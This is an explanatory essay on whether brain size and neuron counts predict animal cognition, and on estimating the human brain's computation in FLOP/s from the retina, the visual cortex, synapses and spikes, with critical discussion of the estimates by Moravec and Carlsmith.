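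*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* responds that carnivores with larger absolute brains also tended to do better, and suggests that the number of cortical neurons explains the pattern. Bears are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because they were the most successful family but the brown bear has only about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for the mass of its cortex. The raccoon family fits better. It came second, with 7 of its 13 animals succeeding, and raccoons have twice the expected number of neurons.

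### Innovation in wild birds

Birdwatchers' reports make it possible to compare hundreds of species without testing them. According to *Behavioral flexibility*, Louis Lefebvre and colleagues collected published reports of birds eating new foods or finding food in new ways, and used the number of reports for each group as an index of its problem-solving ability. Some species get more attention than others, so later studies correct for the number of articles about each one. The index rose with forebrain size relative to body size across 17 orders of birds.

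*Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* (2013) reports that the same index does not rise with absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus, bustards and turkeys have large bodies and few recorded innovations. Ströckens (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance*, notes that the ostrich has the largest brain of any bird but is not known for remarkable abilities. This reputation may come partly from a lack of tests. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025) reports that birds in the group that includes ostriches and emus solved a foraging problem.

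In *Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size*, Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022) estimated the number of neurons in the pallium of 111 bird species and compared it with more than 4,400 feeding innovations, a count given in ScienceAlert's *These are the traits that make some birds smarter than others*. Species with more pallial neurons were more innovative. Adding many neurons to the pallium makes a brain larger both in absolute terms and relative to body size, which may be why each measure of brain size predicts innovation in some studies.

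Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, know of no other study that combines measured neuron numbers with statistics that allow for shared ancestry. They also checked 16 articles that other researchers had cited as showing a close tie between forebrain neurons and cognition, and found that none had considered neuron counts directly.

Innovation counts are an imperfect measure of problem-solving because published anecdotes record that a bird did something new, but not how hard it was. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* tested songbirds in captivity and found that species with more new techniques on record were better at solving problems, but species with more new foods on record were not. Performance also rose with both absolute and relative brain size. So the index probably reflects problem-solving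 if it excludes reports of birds merely trying a new food.

By contrast, *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between brain size and innovation rate in 144 species that people had introduced to new regions (r = −0.046). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.12, which rules out a strong simple correlation. However, people don't choose which birds to transport at random, and the calculation didn't account for shared ancestry.

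### Telling numbers apart, and the case of insects

Telling a larger quantity from a smaller one is a narrower ability than problem-solving, but researchers can measure it on one scale in very different animals. Bryer, Koopman and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity*, combined 49 studies of 672 birds and mammals from 33 species. Their scale is the Weber fraction, w. The model assumes that an animal's impression of a number n varies around n with a standard deviation of w × n, so a smaller w means a more precise sense of number. When an animal compares n₁ with n₂, its chance of being right depends on

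z = |n₁ − n₂| ÷ (w × √(n₁² + n₂²))

where a z of 0 means guessing and a z of 1 means being right 84 percent of the time. For 4 against 8, an animal with a w of 0.5 has a z of 0.89 and is right about 81 percent of the time. With a w of 0.2 it is right almost 99 percent of the time.

Bryer and colleagues tested features of the brain, ways of life and general abilities as predictors of w, and found that the density of neurons in the cortex and general cognitive ability were the strongest. Density cannot be a general measure of capacity, because a mouse's cortex has more than five times the neuron density of a human's.

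The study was in a weaker position to compare neuron number with brain size. Bryer and colleagues had actual neuron counts for only 12 species. For primates without a count, they calculated the number of cortical neurons from brain mass:

cortical neurons = 37.8 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.891

For those species, the "neuron number" is calculated from brain mass, so any advantage it has over brain mass as a predictor can't be biological. Any study that fills in missing neuron counts this way has the same problem. Caspar and colleagues criticize a 2024 review by Andrew Barron and Faelan Mourmourakis for estimating many of its neuron numbers by unreliable methods.

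Insects are strong evidence against using brain size as a measure of information-processing capacity. *Does Brain Size Matter?*, by Christof Koch in Scientific American, points out that honeybees recognize faces, find their way through complex mazes and use dances to tell nestmates where food is, all with fewer than a million neurons and a brain about a millionth the size of ours. *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), by Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven, argues that much of the extra tissue in a large brain repeats circuits that a small brain already has. According to the paper, this repetition gives an animal sharper senses, finer control of movement and more storage, but not necessarily new kinds of behaviour.

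This is a good argument against inferring the *variety* of an animal's abilities from the size of its brain. It is much weaker against inferring capacity, because precision and storage also take processing. Bees, for example, are imprecise at telling numbers apart. Bryer and colleagues cite an experiment in which bees chose correctly between 4 and 8 only 54 percent of the time when correct choices earned a reward, and 64 percent of the time when errors also brought a penalty. If the formula above applies to bees, the 64 percent score implies a w of about 1.2, though Bryer and colleagues warn that insects may judge quantity by a different mechanism.

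### Breeding guppies for larger brains

These comparisons are all correlations, so an unmeasured trait could explain any of them. Selective breeding is closer to an experiment. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to body size, with three separate lines of each. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues then used the isotropic fractionator to examine 53 females from the fifth generation (*Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons*, 2019).

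The large-brained females had brains about 15.4 percent heavier, with 11.9 percent more neurons. Neuron density did not differ significantly between the lines, so selecting for heavier brains increased the number of neurons roughly in proportion to mass. The forebrain also gained neurons. The proportions of 11 brain regions were the same in both kinds of line, so the experiment can't show which region matters.

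Earlier tests found that fish from the large-brained lines were better at numerical learning, maze learning and reversal learning, and at choosing mates and avoiding predators. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision does not explain these results. This is the best evidence that selecting for a larger brain can improve performance within a species.

The fish experiment does not show that the extra neurons caused the improvement, because selection may also have changed the brain's connections or chemistry. With only three lines of each kind, chance differences between lines are also a concern. The neuron study used different fish from the ones tested, so nobody knows whether the individuals with the most neurons learned best. Caspar and colleagues cite a study of laboratory mice that found no relationship between neuron number and performance in individual animals.

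### Brain volume and test scores in people

Researchers can measure living people's brain volume with scanners and compare it with their intelligence test scores. In 2016, Scientific American gave the correlation as 0.3 to 0.4, but larger datasets suggest it is lower. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24 in a 2015 meta-analysis of 88 studies with more than 8,000 people, and Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in 2019 among 13,608 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

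The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that one measure accounts for. That is 9 to 16 percent for correlations of 0.3 to 0.4, about 6 percent for 0.24, and less than 4 percent for 0.19. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.24 works out as follows for someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average:

expected advantage = 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points

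remaining spread = 15 × √(1 − 0.24²) ≈ 14.6 points

Knowing someone's brain volume therefore narrows the spread of likely scores only from 15 points to 14.6, so it barely helps predict their score. The correlation also does not show that larger brain volume causes higher scores. Koch thinks it more likely that other factors influence both.

Sex differences are another reason for caution about using brain volume as a proxy. Men and women have the same average IQ, but in one imaging study of 46 adults, men's brains averaged 1,274 cubic centimetres and women's 1,131, a difference of 13 percent. Koch found this puzzling partly because older counts gave men 23 billion cortical neurons and women 19 billion. Newer counts by Castro-Fonseca and colleagues are nearly equal for men and women, which removes most of the puzzle. These counts also mean that the correlation between IQ and brain volume in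 living people is a poor test of the effect of neuron number.

### The critics of brain size

Susan Healy extended her and Candy Rowe's objection to whole-brain comparisons in *Adding the neuro to cognition* (2022). She describes whole-brain size as at best a "very crude measure" of cognition, because it includes tissue that controls hormones, emotion and movement. Counting all the neurons in a brain has the same drawback. Corina Logan and colleagues made a related case in *Beyond Brain Size* (2018), urging researchers to study particular circuits and abilities before comparing large numbers of species.

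Healy's preferred example is food-storing birds, which hide hundreds or thousands of seeds and later remember where they put them. These birds have a larger hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, than birds that don't store food, and damaging the hippocampus impairs their ability to find hidden food. Yet for years, laboratory tests did not consistently show that food-storing birds had better spatial memory. When tests did find a difference among tits, it was in how long the birds remembered a place, not how many places they could remember.

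Clearer results came from comparing populations of one species. Black-capped chickadees from Alaska store more food than those from Colorado, recover more of it and have a larger hippocampus. Even for one brain region and one ability, finding a relationship between size and performance took decades and depended on comparing very close relatives. Mixed results from whole-brain comparisons are therefore less surprising, and any single comparison is harder to trust.

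Barron and Mourmourakis criticize neuron number as well as size. They argue that the correlations are noisy and get weaker as a sample includes more distant groups. Their explanation is that extra neurons can affect what a network can do in different ways, depending on whether they add a layer, a new pathway or more units of the same kind.

Barton and Barrett reject the search for a single measure of intelligence. They compare it to arguing over whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders is the better measure. Both may predict a car's acceleration, but neither explains how the engine works, and using them to compare cars with aircraft makes even less sense. They also deny that researchers can separate "cognitive" tissue from tissue for sensing and moving. In primates, visual signals reach much of the cortex, and visual areas outside the primary visual cortex take part in attention,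 working memory and handling numbers.

Defenders of the proxy can reply that crude measures still have some predictive value. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* stresses that studies of primates have repeatedly found that absolute brain size or the neocortex ratio predicts performance, and the guppies responded to selection on the whole brain. Caspar and colleagues accept that neuron number is one of many factors in cognition, but note that the evidence that it makes an outstanding contribution is ambiguous even in primates, the best-studied group.

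Brains sense and move as well as think, so brain size can't be a pure measure of intelligence. This objection is much weaker against an estimate of total computation, which should include sensing and movement anyway. Someone who accepts Barton and Barrett's argument can still count neurons to estimate that total, but can't expect it to predict scores on a test of reasoning.

### How clever was *Tyrannosaurus*?

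In 2023, Herculano-Houzel estimated from skull cavities that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about 3 billion neurons in its forebrain, roughly as many as a baboon. She inferred that it had been capable of similarly complex behaviour, possibly including tool use. Her account is disputed, and nobody can test the animal's abilities to check it.

She inferred brain size from the volume of the skull cavity, forebrain size from brain size, the number of neurons from forebrain size and an assumed density, and behaviour from the number of neurons. In 2024, Caspar and colleagues challenged most of these steps. A crocodile's brain fills much less of its skull cavity than a bird's does, and they thought the same was true of many dinosaurs. They also left the olfactory bulbs, which handle smell, out of their estimates. They estimated that *T. rex* had a few hundred million forebrain neurons if its neuron density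 was like a reptile's, and over a billion if it was like a bird's.

Uncertainties about brain size and neuron density multiply. Suppose the brain might have filled anything from a third of the cavity to nearly all of it, and that bird-like tissue has five times as many neurons per gram as reptile-like tissue. The highest estimate of the number of neurons is then about 15 times the lowest, without counting any uncertainty about behaviour.

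Jensen and colleagues criticized the 2024 paper, arguing that a cold-blooded reptile is the wrong model for a warm-blooded dinosaur. They relied on the endothermic brain hypothesis, which Mathias Osvath and colleagues had recently proposed. It holds that warm-blooded animals need far more food and so evolved larger brains, with more densely packed neurons, to search for it efficiently. If that is right, *T. rex*'s warm blood would be a reason to expect it had a more bird-like brain.

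Caspar and colleagues tested this idea against fossils in their December 2025 reply. They listed extinct groups with evidence of warm-bloodedness, including several kinds of dinosaur and the marine ichthyosaurs and plesiosaurs, and found that most show no marked brain enlargement. Theropods, the group that includes *T. rex*, were probably warm-blooded from the Triassic period, but some lineages still had small, simple brains about 150 million years later. Cold-blooded animals can also have densely packed neurons. The guppies that Marhounová and colleagues studied have about 900 million neurons per gram of brain, some 16 times the human figure, although such tiny brains are usually dense.

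No one can measure neuron density from a skull cavity, so the fossils are evidence against only part of the hypothesis. That part still matters because it is the only part anyone can check in an extinct animal.

Caspar and colleagues also questioned the last step, inferring behaviour from neuron numbers. They calculated that body mass accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron number across mammals, about 90 percent within primates, and 60 percent across birds. A very large dinosaur might therefore have had many neurons simply because of its size. They also note that male southern elephant seals are far bigger than females and have brains weighing 1,431 g, compared with 899 g for females.

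This argument is limited, since a strong correlation with body mass does not show that the neurons serve the body. Larger animals could also have more neurons because their behaviour is more complex. Caspar and colleagues also claim that humans have about as many neurons as our body size predicts. This is hard to reconcile with the human brain being about three times as heavy as expected for a primate of our size, because the number of neurons in primates is almost proportional to brain mass. A threefold excess can look small on a graph with logarithmic axes, but it is a large difference when making estimates.

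They also withdrew one of their own arguments from 2024, which cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than humans but no greater cognitive ability. The fractionator count for the minke whale suggests that the earlier whale numbers were far too high, so the example no longer works. These debates depend heavily on a few uncertain numbers, so a new cell count can undermine an argument about behaviour.

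By the end of the exchange, Caspar's and Jensen's teams agreed on the main point, that no one can reliably estimate how many neurons an extinct dinosaur had or use such an estimate to infer how complex its cognition was. They still disagree about how well neuron number predicts cognition in living animals.

### From test scores to operations per second

Behavioural scores can help rank species, but they have no fixed relationship to the amount of processing behind them. Suppose two species differ by 20 points on a test. The higher-scoring species' brain does ten times as much processing if each tenfold increase in operations per second adds 20 points, but only about three times as much if each tenfold increase adds 40. Nobody has measured operations per second independently in these animals, so the scores fit either assumption.

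The survey supports a ranking of birds and primates, which is compatible with ability rising in a straight line, levelling off or rising more and more steeply. Slate Star Codex overlooked this when it inferred from the ranking that the abilities of AI systems similar to animal brains should rise roughly in line with computing power.

Total brain size is a reasonable predictor of broad differences in performance among primates, though with many exceptions. Between distant groups such as birds and mammals, the number of pallial or cortical neurons predicts performance better than brain mass does, but still only weakly. Estimating a brain's computation in FLOP/s requires evidence about what neural tissue computes and how many operations a machine would need to do the same.

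## Estimating the brain's computation from the retina or visual cortex

Computers can already do some of the work of a few pieces of nervous tissue, and engineers can count the operations this takes. The functional method multiplies that cost by how much larger the whole brain is:

brain compute estimate = cost of imitating one piece × (size of brain ÷ size of piece)

Estimating the brain's computation from the retina or visual cortex is the most direct use of brain size in AI forecasting. The estimator has to choose whether "size" means volume, mass, energy use, or the number of neurons or synapses. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) stresses that a sound estimate of this kind gives an amount of computing that would be enough to match the brain with the right software. The minimum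 needed might be much lower.

### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports on a small patch of the image, signalling a difference in brightness between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). Programs for robot vision did similar jobs, so Moravec knew roughly what they cost. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the sum:

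1. For each image, the retina makes about a million edge and motion detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, or 100 million per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, so matching it takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

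If one instruction is worth about one FLOP, as Carlsmith assumes, the result is 10^14 FLOP/s.

Moravec used chess to support his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to one running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency. A brain estimate of 10^13 instructions per second would have required an efficiency of about a third, and one of 10^15 about a three-hundredth, and neither is obviously wrong. Carlsmith also points out that evolution did not optimize the brain for board games, so the computation a machine needs to play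 them is a poor guide to the brain's capacity.

Moravec also checked his estimate against memory. With 100 trillion synapses storing one byte each, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, roughly the ratio computers have kept. But the figure of one byte per synapse was a guess, and Moravec noted that machines built to work faster or slower than people do have quite different ratios.

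### How many retinas make a brain?

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his estimate of the brain's computation had risen tenfold twice. In the early 1970s, he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s, he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13. In the 1990s, he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14.

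He slightly misremembers the middle figure. *After Life*, which contains an earlier version of the calculation, says the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, and uses "a compromise factor of 10,000". The neuron ratio alone would have given an estimate of 10^12. With his figure of 100 million retinal neurons and the modern count of 86 billion for the brain, the multiplier is 860 and the estimate is 8.6 × 10^11.

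The volume ratio is also uncertain. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, which makes a 1,500 cubic centimetre brain 30,000 times as large, not 100,000. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar for a much larger retina, with an area of 2,500 square millimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres. Its volume is 0.4 cubic centimetres, which reduces the multiplier to 3,750.

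Sources differ just as widely on the retina's weight and energy use. Moravec used a weight of 0.02 g, while Stanford University's *Vision* gives 0.5 g and a power consumption of 0.1 watts. The table applies each multiplier to Moravec's 1,000 MIPS, assuming the brain weighs 1,500 g and uses 20 watts.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use (retina 0.1 W) | 200 | 2 × 10^11 |
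| Neurons (retina 100 million) | 860 | 8.6 × 10^11 |
| Mass (retina 0.5 g) | 3,000 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Volume (retina 0.4 cm³) | 3,750 | 3.8 × 10^12 |
| Energy use (Carlsmith's ratio) | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Neurons, leaving out rods (retina 15 million) | 5,700 | 5.7 × 10^12 |
| Volume (retina 0.05 cm³) | 30,000 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Mass (retina 0.02 g) | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Synapses (retina 1 billion, brain 170 trillion) | 170,000 | 1.7 × 10^14 |

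The highest estimate is 850 times the lowest, although every row uses the same figure for the retina's computation. Carlsmith's own multipliers range from 1,000 to a million.

The choice of measure matters so much because the retina's neurons are densely packed and have few connections. On Moravec's dimensions, the retina has about 35 times as many neurons per cubic centimetre as the brain's average, and on Sarpeshkar's, more than four times as many. About 95 million of its cells are rods, which detect dim light and contribute little in daylight. With a billion synapses among 100 million neurons, the retina averages ten synapses per neuron, compared with about 10,000 in the cortex.

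In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) called Moravec's hypothesis provocative but faulted him for not anticipating objections. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the brain differ in structure and in the constraints on their tissue. He preferred to scale by neuron count. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons or one large one with the same energy and materials, so counting neurons overrates tissue made of small cells.

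Moravec's case for scaling by volume is stronger than the case for scaling by neuron count. His retinal estimate allows each neuron only ten instructions per second, and a neuron with 10,000 inputs probably does more computation than one with ten. The low energy use of the cerebellum's small neurons also favours volume over neuron count. But scaling by volume does not support the multiplier he used. If the retina has a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres, it lowers his estimate for the brain from 10^14 to about 4 × 10^12 instructions per second. Only scaling by synapse count still supports the higher figure, and Carlsmith could not trace the source of the retinal synapse count.

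### What it costs to imitate a retina

The estimate of the retina's computation is even less certain than the multiplier. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) estimated that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions instead of 100. He also knew that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. At 300 instructions per detection and 50 images per second, matching the retina would take 15,000 MIPS, 15 times the original figure.

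The sum also leaves out much of what the retina does. According to Carlsmith, the retina can anticipate the position of a moving object, signal that an expected flash did not appear, adapt to different light levels and suppress vision while the eyes jump between points.

Neuroscientists have since built artificial neural networks that imitate retinal cells more closely. They show a retina a film, record the spikes of its ganglion cells, and train a network to predict those spikes from the same film. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. These networks predicted a cell's response almost as accurately as the cell's own variability allows.

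Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) gives the arithmetic for a network of this kind from Baccus's laboratory at Stanford. The network takes in 50 by 50 pixels at 40 moments, ten milliseconds apart. Its first layer has eight sets of 36 by 36 units, and each unit looks at a patch of 15 by 15 pixels over all 40 moments:

(40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 × 8 ≈ 187 million FLOP

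The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per input, and the 1 stands for a threshold. Two more layers add about 10 million FLOP. The network makes 100 predictions per second, so it needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict one ganglion cell. Moravec had allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first layer does 95 percent of the arithmetic and many ganglion cells can share it. The cost per cell depends heavily on how many do:

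| Ganglion cells sharing the network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a million cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 10 (a typical experiment has 5 to 15) | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 676 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 2,500 (one per pixel) | 9 × 10^6 | 9 × 10^12 |

Carlsmith used the last row, rounded to 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole retina, but said he had no clear way to choose the number of cells. He derived 10^14 FLOP/s from a different network, by Eleanor Batty and colleagues. These figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's, and scaling them up to the brain gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

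The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and motion, while the networks reproduce the spikes of each cell. Carlsmith suspects that the networks use far more computation than the retina's task requires, since nobody has shown that they need to be so large. He found it surprising that the functions Moravec omitted could multiply the required computation by 10,000 or more. Image classifiers add to his doubts, because some need only about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten 224 by 224 pixel colour images per second, yet they both detect edges and recognize objects.

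Two retina specialists also lean towards models that need less computation. Baccus expected that a fairly small network would be enough, and that building in some of the retina's own mechanisms could simplify his own model. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister said that compact models, which treat each neuron as a single point, explain about 80 percent of the variance in the retina's response to natural scenes. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on how hard the brain is to simulate. Users of artificial retinas were still functionally blind, but he blamed the connection between electrodes and nerve fibres, not a lack of computing power.

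A complete model might also need more computation than the present ones, because they cover only some of what a retina does. Baccus's group had barely tested its network in dim light and had not checked whether it reproduced correlations between cells. The test material is also narrow. *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina* (2025) describes a widely available set of recordings from 26 salamander cells, made with still photographs that the experimenters jittered to imitate eye movements, so nothing in the films approaches or recedes.

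Newer work has not established how large a network must be to model the retina. The review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) calls deep networks the most successful models so far and concludes that modeling responses to natural scenes seems to require at least three layers. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), a model of 36 retinal cells had a median correlation of 0.42 with the recorded responses, or 0.60 after a correction for noise in the recordings. Because the fit is this imperfect, the amount of computation a network uses can't be treated as the amount a retina uses.

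Even with a perfect model of the retina, we would not know whether the rest of the brain computes in the same way. The retina learns less than other neural tissue, and its signals flow mostly in one direction, while regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another. When asked whether a cortical neuron would take about as much computation to model as a retinal one, Baccus answered "maybe". Moravec argued that because vision is so important to survival, evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average neural tissue. If so, scaling up from the retina would overestimate the brain's computation.

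### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also started from the visual cortex, which brings the comparison closer to the rest of the brain but makes it harder to say what the tissue does. He compared it with networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. One of these, EfficientNet-B2, has roughly human accuracy on that task and uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images per second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The estimate for the brain is then

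10^10 FLOP/s × extra cost of truly human-level classification ÷ share of the brain that the task uses

Carlsmith had to guess both of the other quantities.

| Estimate | Share of the brain | Extra cost | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

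For these shares, he assumed that classification uses 10 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, 1 percent of it, or 1 percent of the capacity of the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. He gives each share as a range because he was unsure how many neurons these areas hold.

The extra computation allows for ways in which people still did better than classifiers. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, while a typical classifier takes in 150,000 values, which suggests a factor of about ten. A classifier that coped better with unfamiliar photographs used about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith wrote of the factor of 1,000 that he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air".

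There is some evidence that image classifiers and the visual cortex perform related computations. Santiago Cadena and colleagues found that a network trained to classify images could explain about half of the explainable variance in the spikes of neurons in monkey V1. However, they included only the roughly half of recorded neurons that responded reliably enough to the images, and the image accounted for only about 28 percent of the variance in those neurons on average. Multiplying half by 28 percent by half gives 7 percent of the variance in V1's activity. That is well above the 1 percent in Carlsmith's high estimate, but explaining 7 percent of the variance isn't the same as performing 7 percent of V1's computation.

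In mice, V1 activity also reflects the animal's movements and its estimate of where it is in a maze. An image classifier does nothing comparable, so there may be no correct figure for the fraction of V1's work that it does. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

Using larger image-recognition systems has changed the estimate without making it more reliable. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* uses CoAtNet-7, which needs 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image, and treats it as equivalent to all of V1. At ten images per second, scaling up by V1's share of brain volume (1 percent) gives 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and scaling up by its share of neurons (0.3 percent) gives about 8 × 10^15. The same calculations with EfficientNet-B2 would give 10^12 and 3 × 10^12. The choice of classifier changes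 the estimate 2,600-fold, compared with only threefold for the choice between volume and neurons.

A better classifier makes it less necessary to guess how much computation human-level performance would take. But engineers often make a network much larger for a small gain in accuracy, so the size of the best system does not show how much computation the task requires.

Models of recorded neurons could remove the need to guess what share of the brain a network imitates. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a network that Wang and colleagues trained on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. An estimator would know exactly which neurons the network imitates, and that they number about a thousandth of those in a mouse's brain. As with the retina, the estimator would still have to decide how accurate the imitation must be and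 find the smallest network that achieves it.

Other tasks have produced lower figures. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, compared a speech recognition system that used 10^9 FLOP/s with at least 0.1 percent of the brain, which gives at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also compared a translation system that used 10^11 FLOP/s with 1 percent of the brain, which gives 10^13. The research group AI Impacts (2015, later updated) reviewed such estimates and reports that Drexler's comparisons together put the brain's basic capacity below 10^15 FLOP/s. His comparisons depend on the same kind of guess about what share of the brain performs each task.

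Carlsmith gives all functional estimates less weight than those based on synapses and spikes, from which he derived a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. But he takes the visual cortex figures as weak evidence that this range isn't far too low. An estimate well above 10^17 would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does only about a thousandth of the computation needed to replace 1 percent of V1. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts the preferred figure from his survey, 10^15 FLOP/s, instead of making a new estimate.

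### Moravec's animals and his forecast

Moravec used his conversion to compare machines with animals. A chart in Moravec (1998), *Power and Presence*, rates each animal by the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. At 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, a housefly's 100,000 neurons equal 100 million instructions per second (MIPS), about the power of the computer in Navlab, a self-driving van of the 1990s. By 2000 he equated 1,000 MIPS with a guppy, 5,000 with a lizard, 100,000 with a mouse and 5 million with a monkey.

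These ratings depend on how one converts between species. Scaling his human figure by brain mass gives about 33,000 MIPS for a 0.5 g mouse brain, while scaling it by neuron count gives about 83,000. The machines also had different abilities from the animals. Navlab could follow a road, while a fly can land on a ceiling and find a mate.

Moravec's hardware forecast was more successful. In 1998 he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. According to Carlsmith, a V100, a processor widely used for AI, delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000 in 2020. This is about the speed Moravec predicted, at ten times his target price. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the slowest pace in Moravec's account of the decades after the Second World War, the price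 would fall tenfold in under seven years and reach $1,000 around 2027.

The match is less close in other respects. A V100 reaches that speed only on certain kinds of arithmetic, whereas Moravec counted instructions on a general-purpose computer. He also expected a human-level machine to need 100 million megabytes of memory, but a V100 has at most 32,000.

An accurate forecast of when $1,000 machines would reach Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second doesn't show that the brain needs that much computation. If the performance of a $1,000 machine doubles every two years, each factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by 6.6 years. If the brain needs only 10^12 FLOP/s, these machines reached that level about 13 years before they reached Moravec's figure. If it needs 10^18, they will reach that level about 27 years after Moravec's figure.

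Moravec distinguished the date when computers would match the brain's processing power from the date when machines would reach human-level intelligence. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) expected robots running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. But he also called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", because robots had improved quickly once their computers grew from 1 million instructions per second (MIPS) to 1,000 MIPS in the 1990s. In 2000 he predicted that robots with 5,000 MIPS and lizard-like minds would be able to do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010. Personal computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but no such robot went on sale.

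## Estimating the brain's computation from synapses and spikes

The mechanistic method adds up the cost of modelling the brain's own parts, so it needs no guess about how closely the cortex resembles a retina or an image classifier. Instead, the estimator has to decide which details of a neuron a model can leave out. Carlsmith includes only what affects the signals that cells send one another. If a chemical reaction inside a neuron never alters the neuron's output, a model can ignore it, however complicated it is. His sum has four terms, each in FLOP/s:

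brain compute estimate = signals at synapses + decisions to fire + learning + other signalling

### Signals at synapses

The first term of the estimate is the number of synapses times the average number of signals each receives per second times the number of operations needed to model one signal.

Most published estimates of the number of synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15. Measured synapse densities imply 1.8 to 3.4 × 10^14 for the human cortex, towards the bottom of that range.

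The signalling rate is the average rate at which neurons fire. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several early estimates used about that figure as the average. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in 1998 and arrived at roughly 10^17 operations per second. However, the brain doesn't have enough energy for such a rate. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated how much energy a spike uses and found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each cortical neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. His own estimate for the cortex was 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 if he chose every assumption to minimize the energy used per spike.

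Recordings from living brains show average firing rates from 0.01 to 10 spikes per second, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on the brain's energy use and uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

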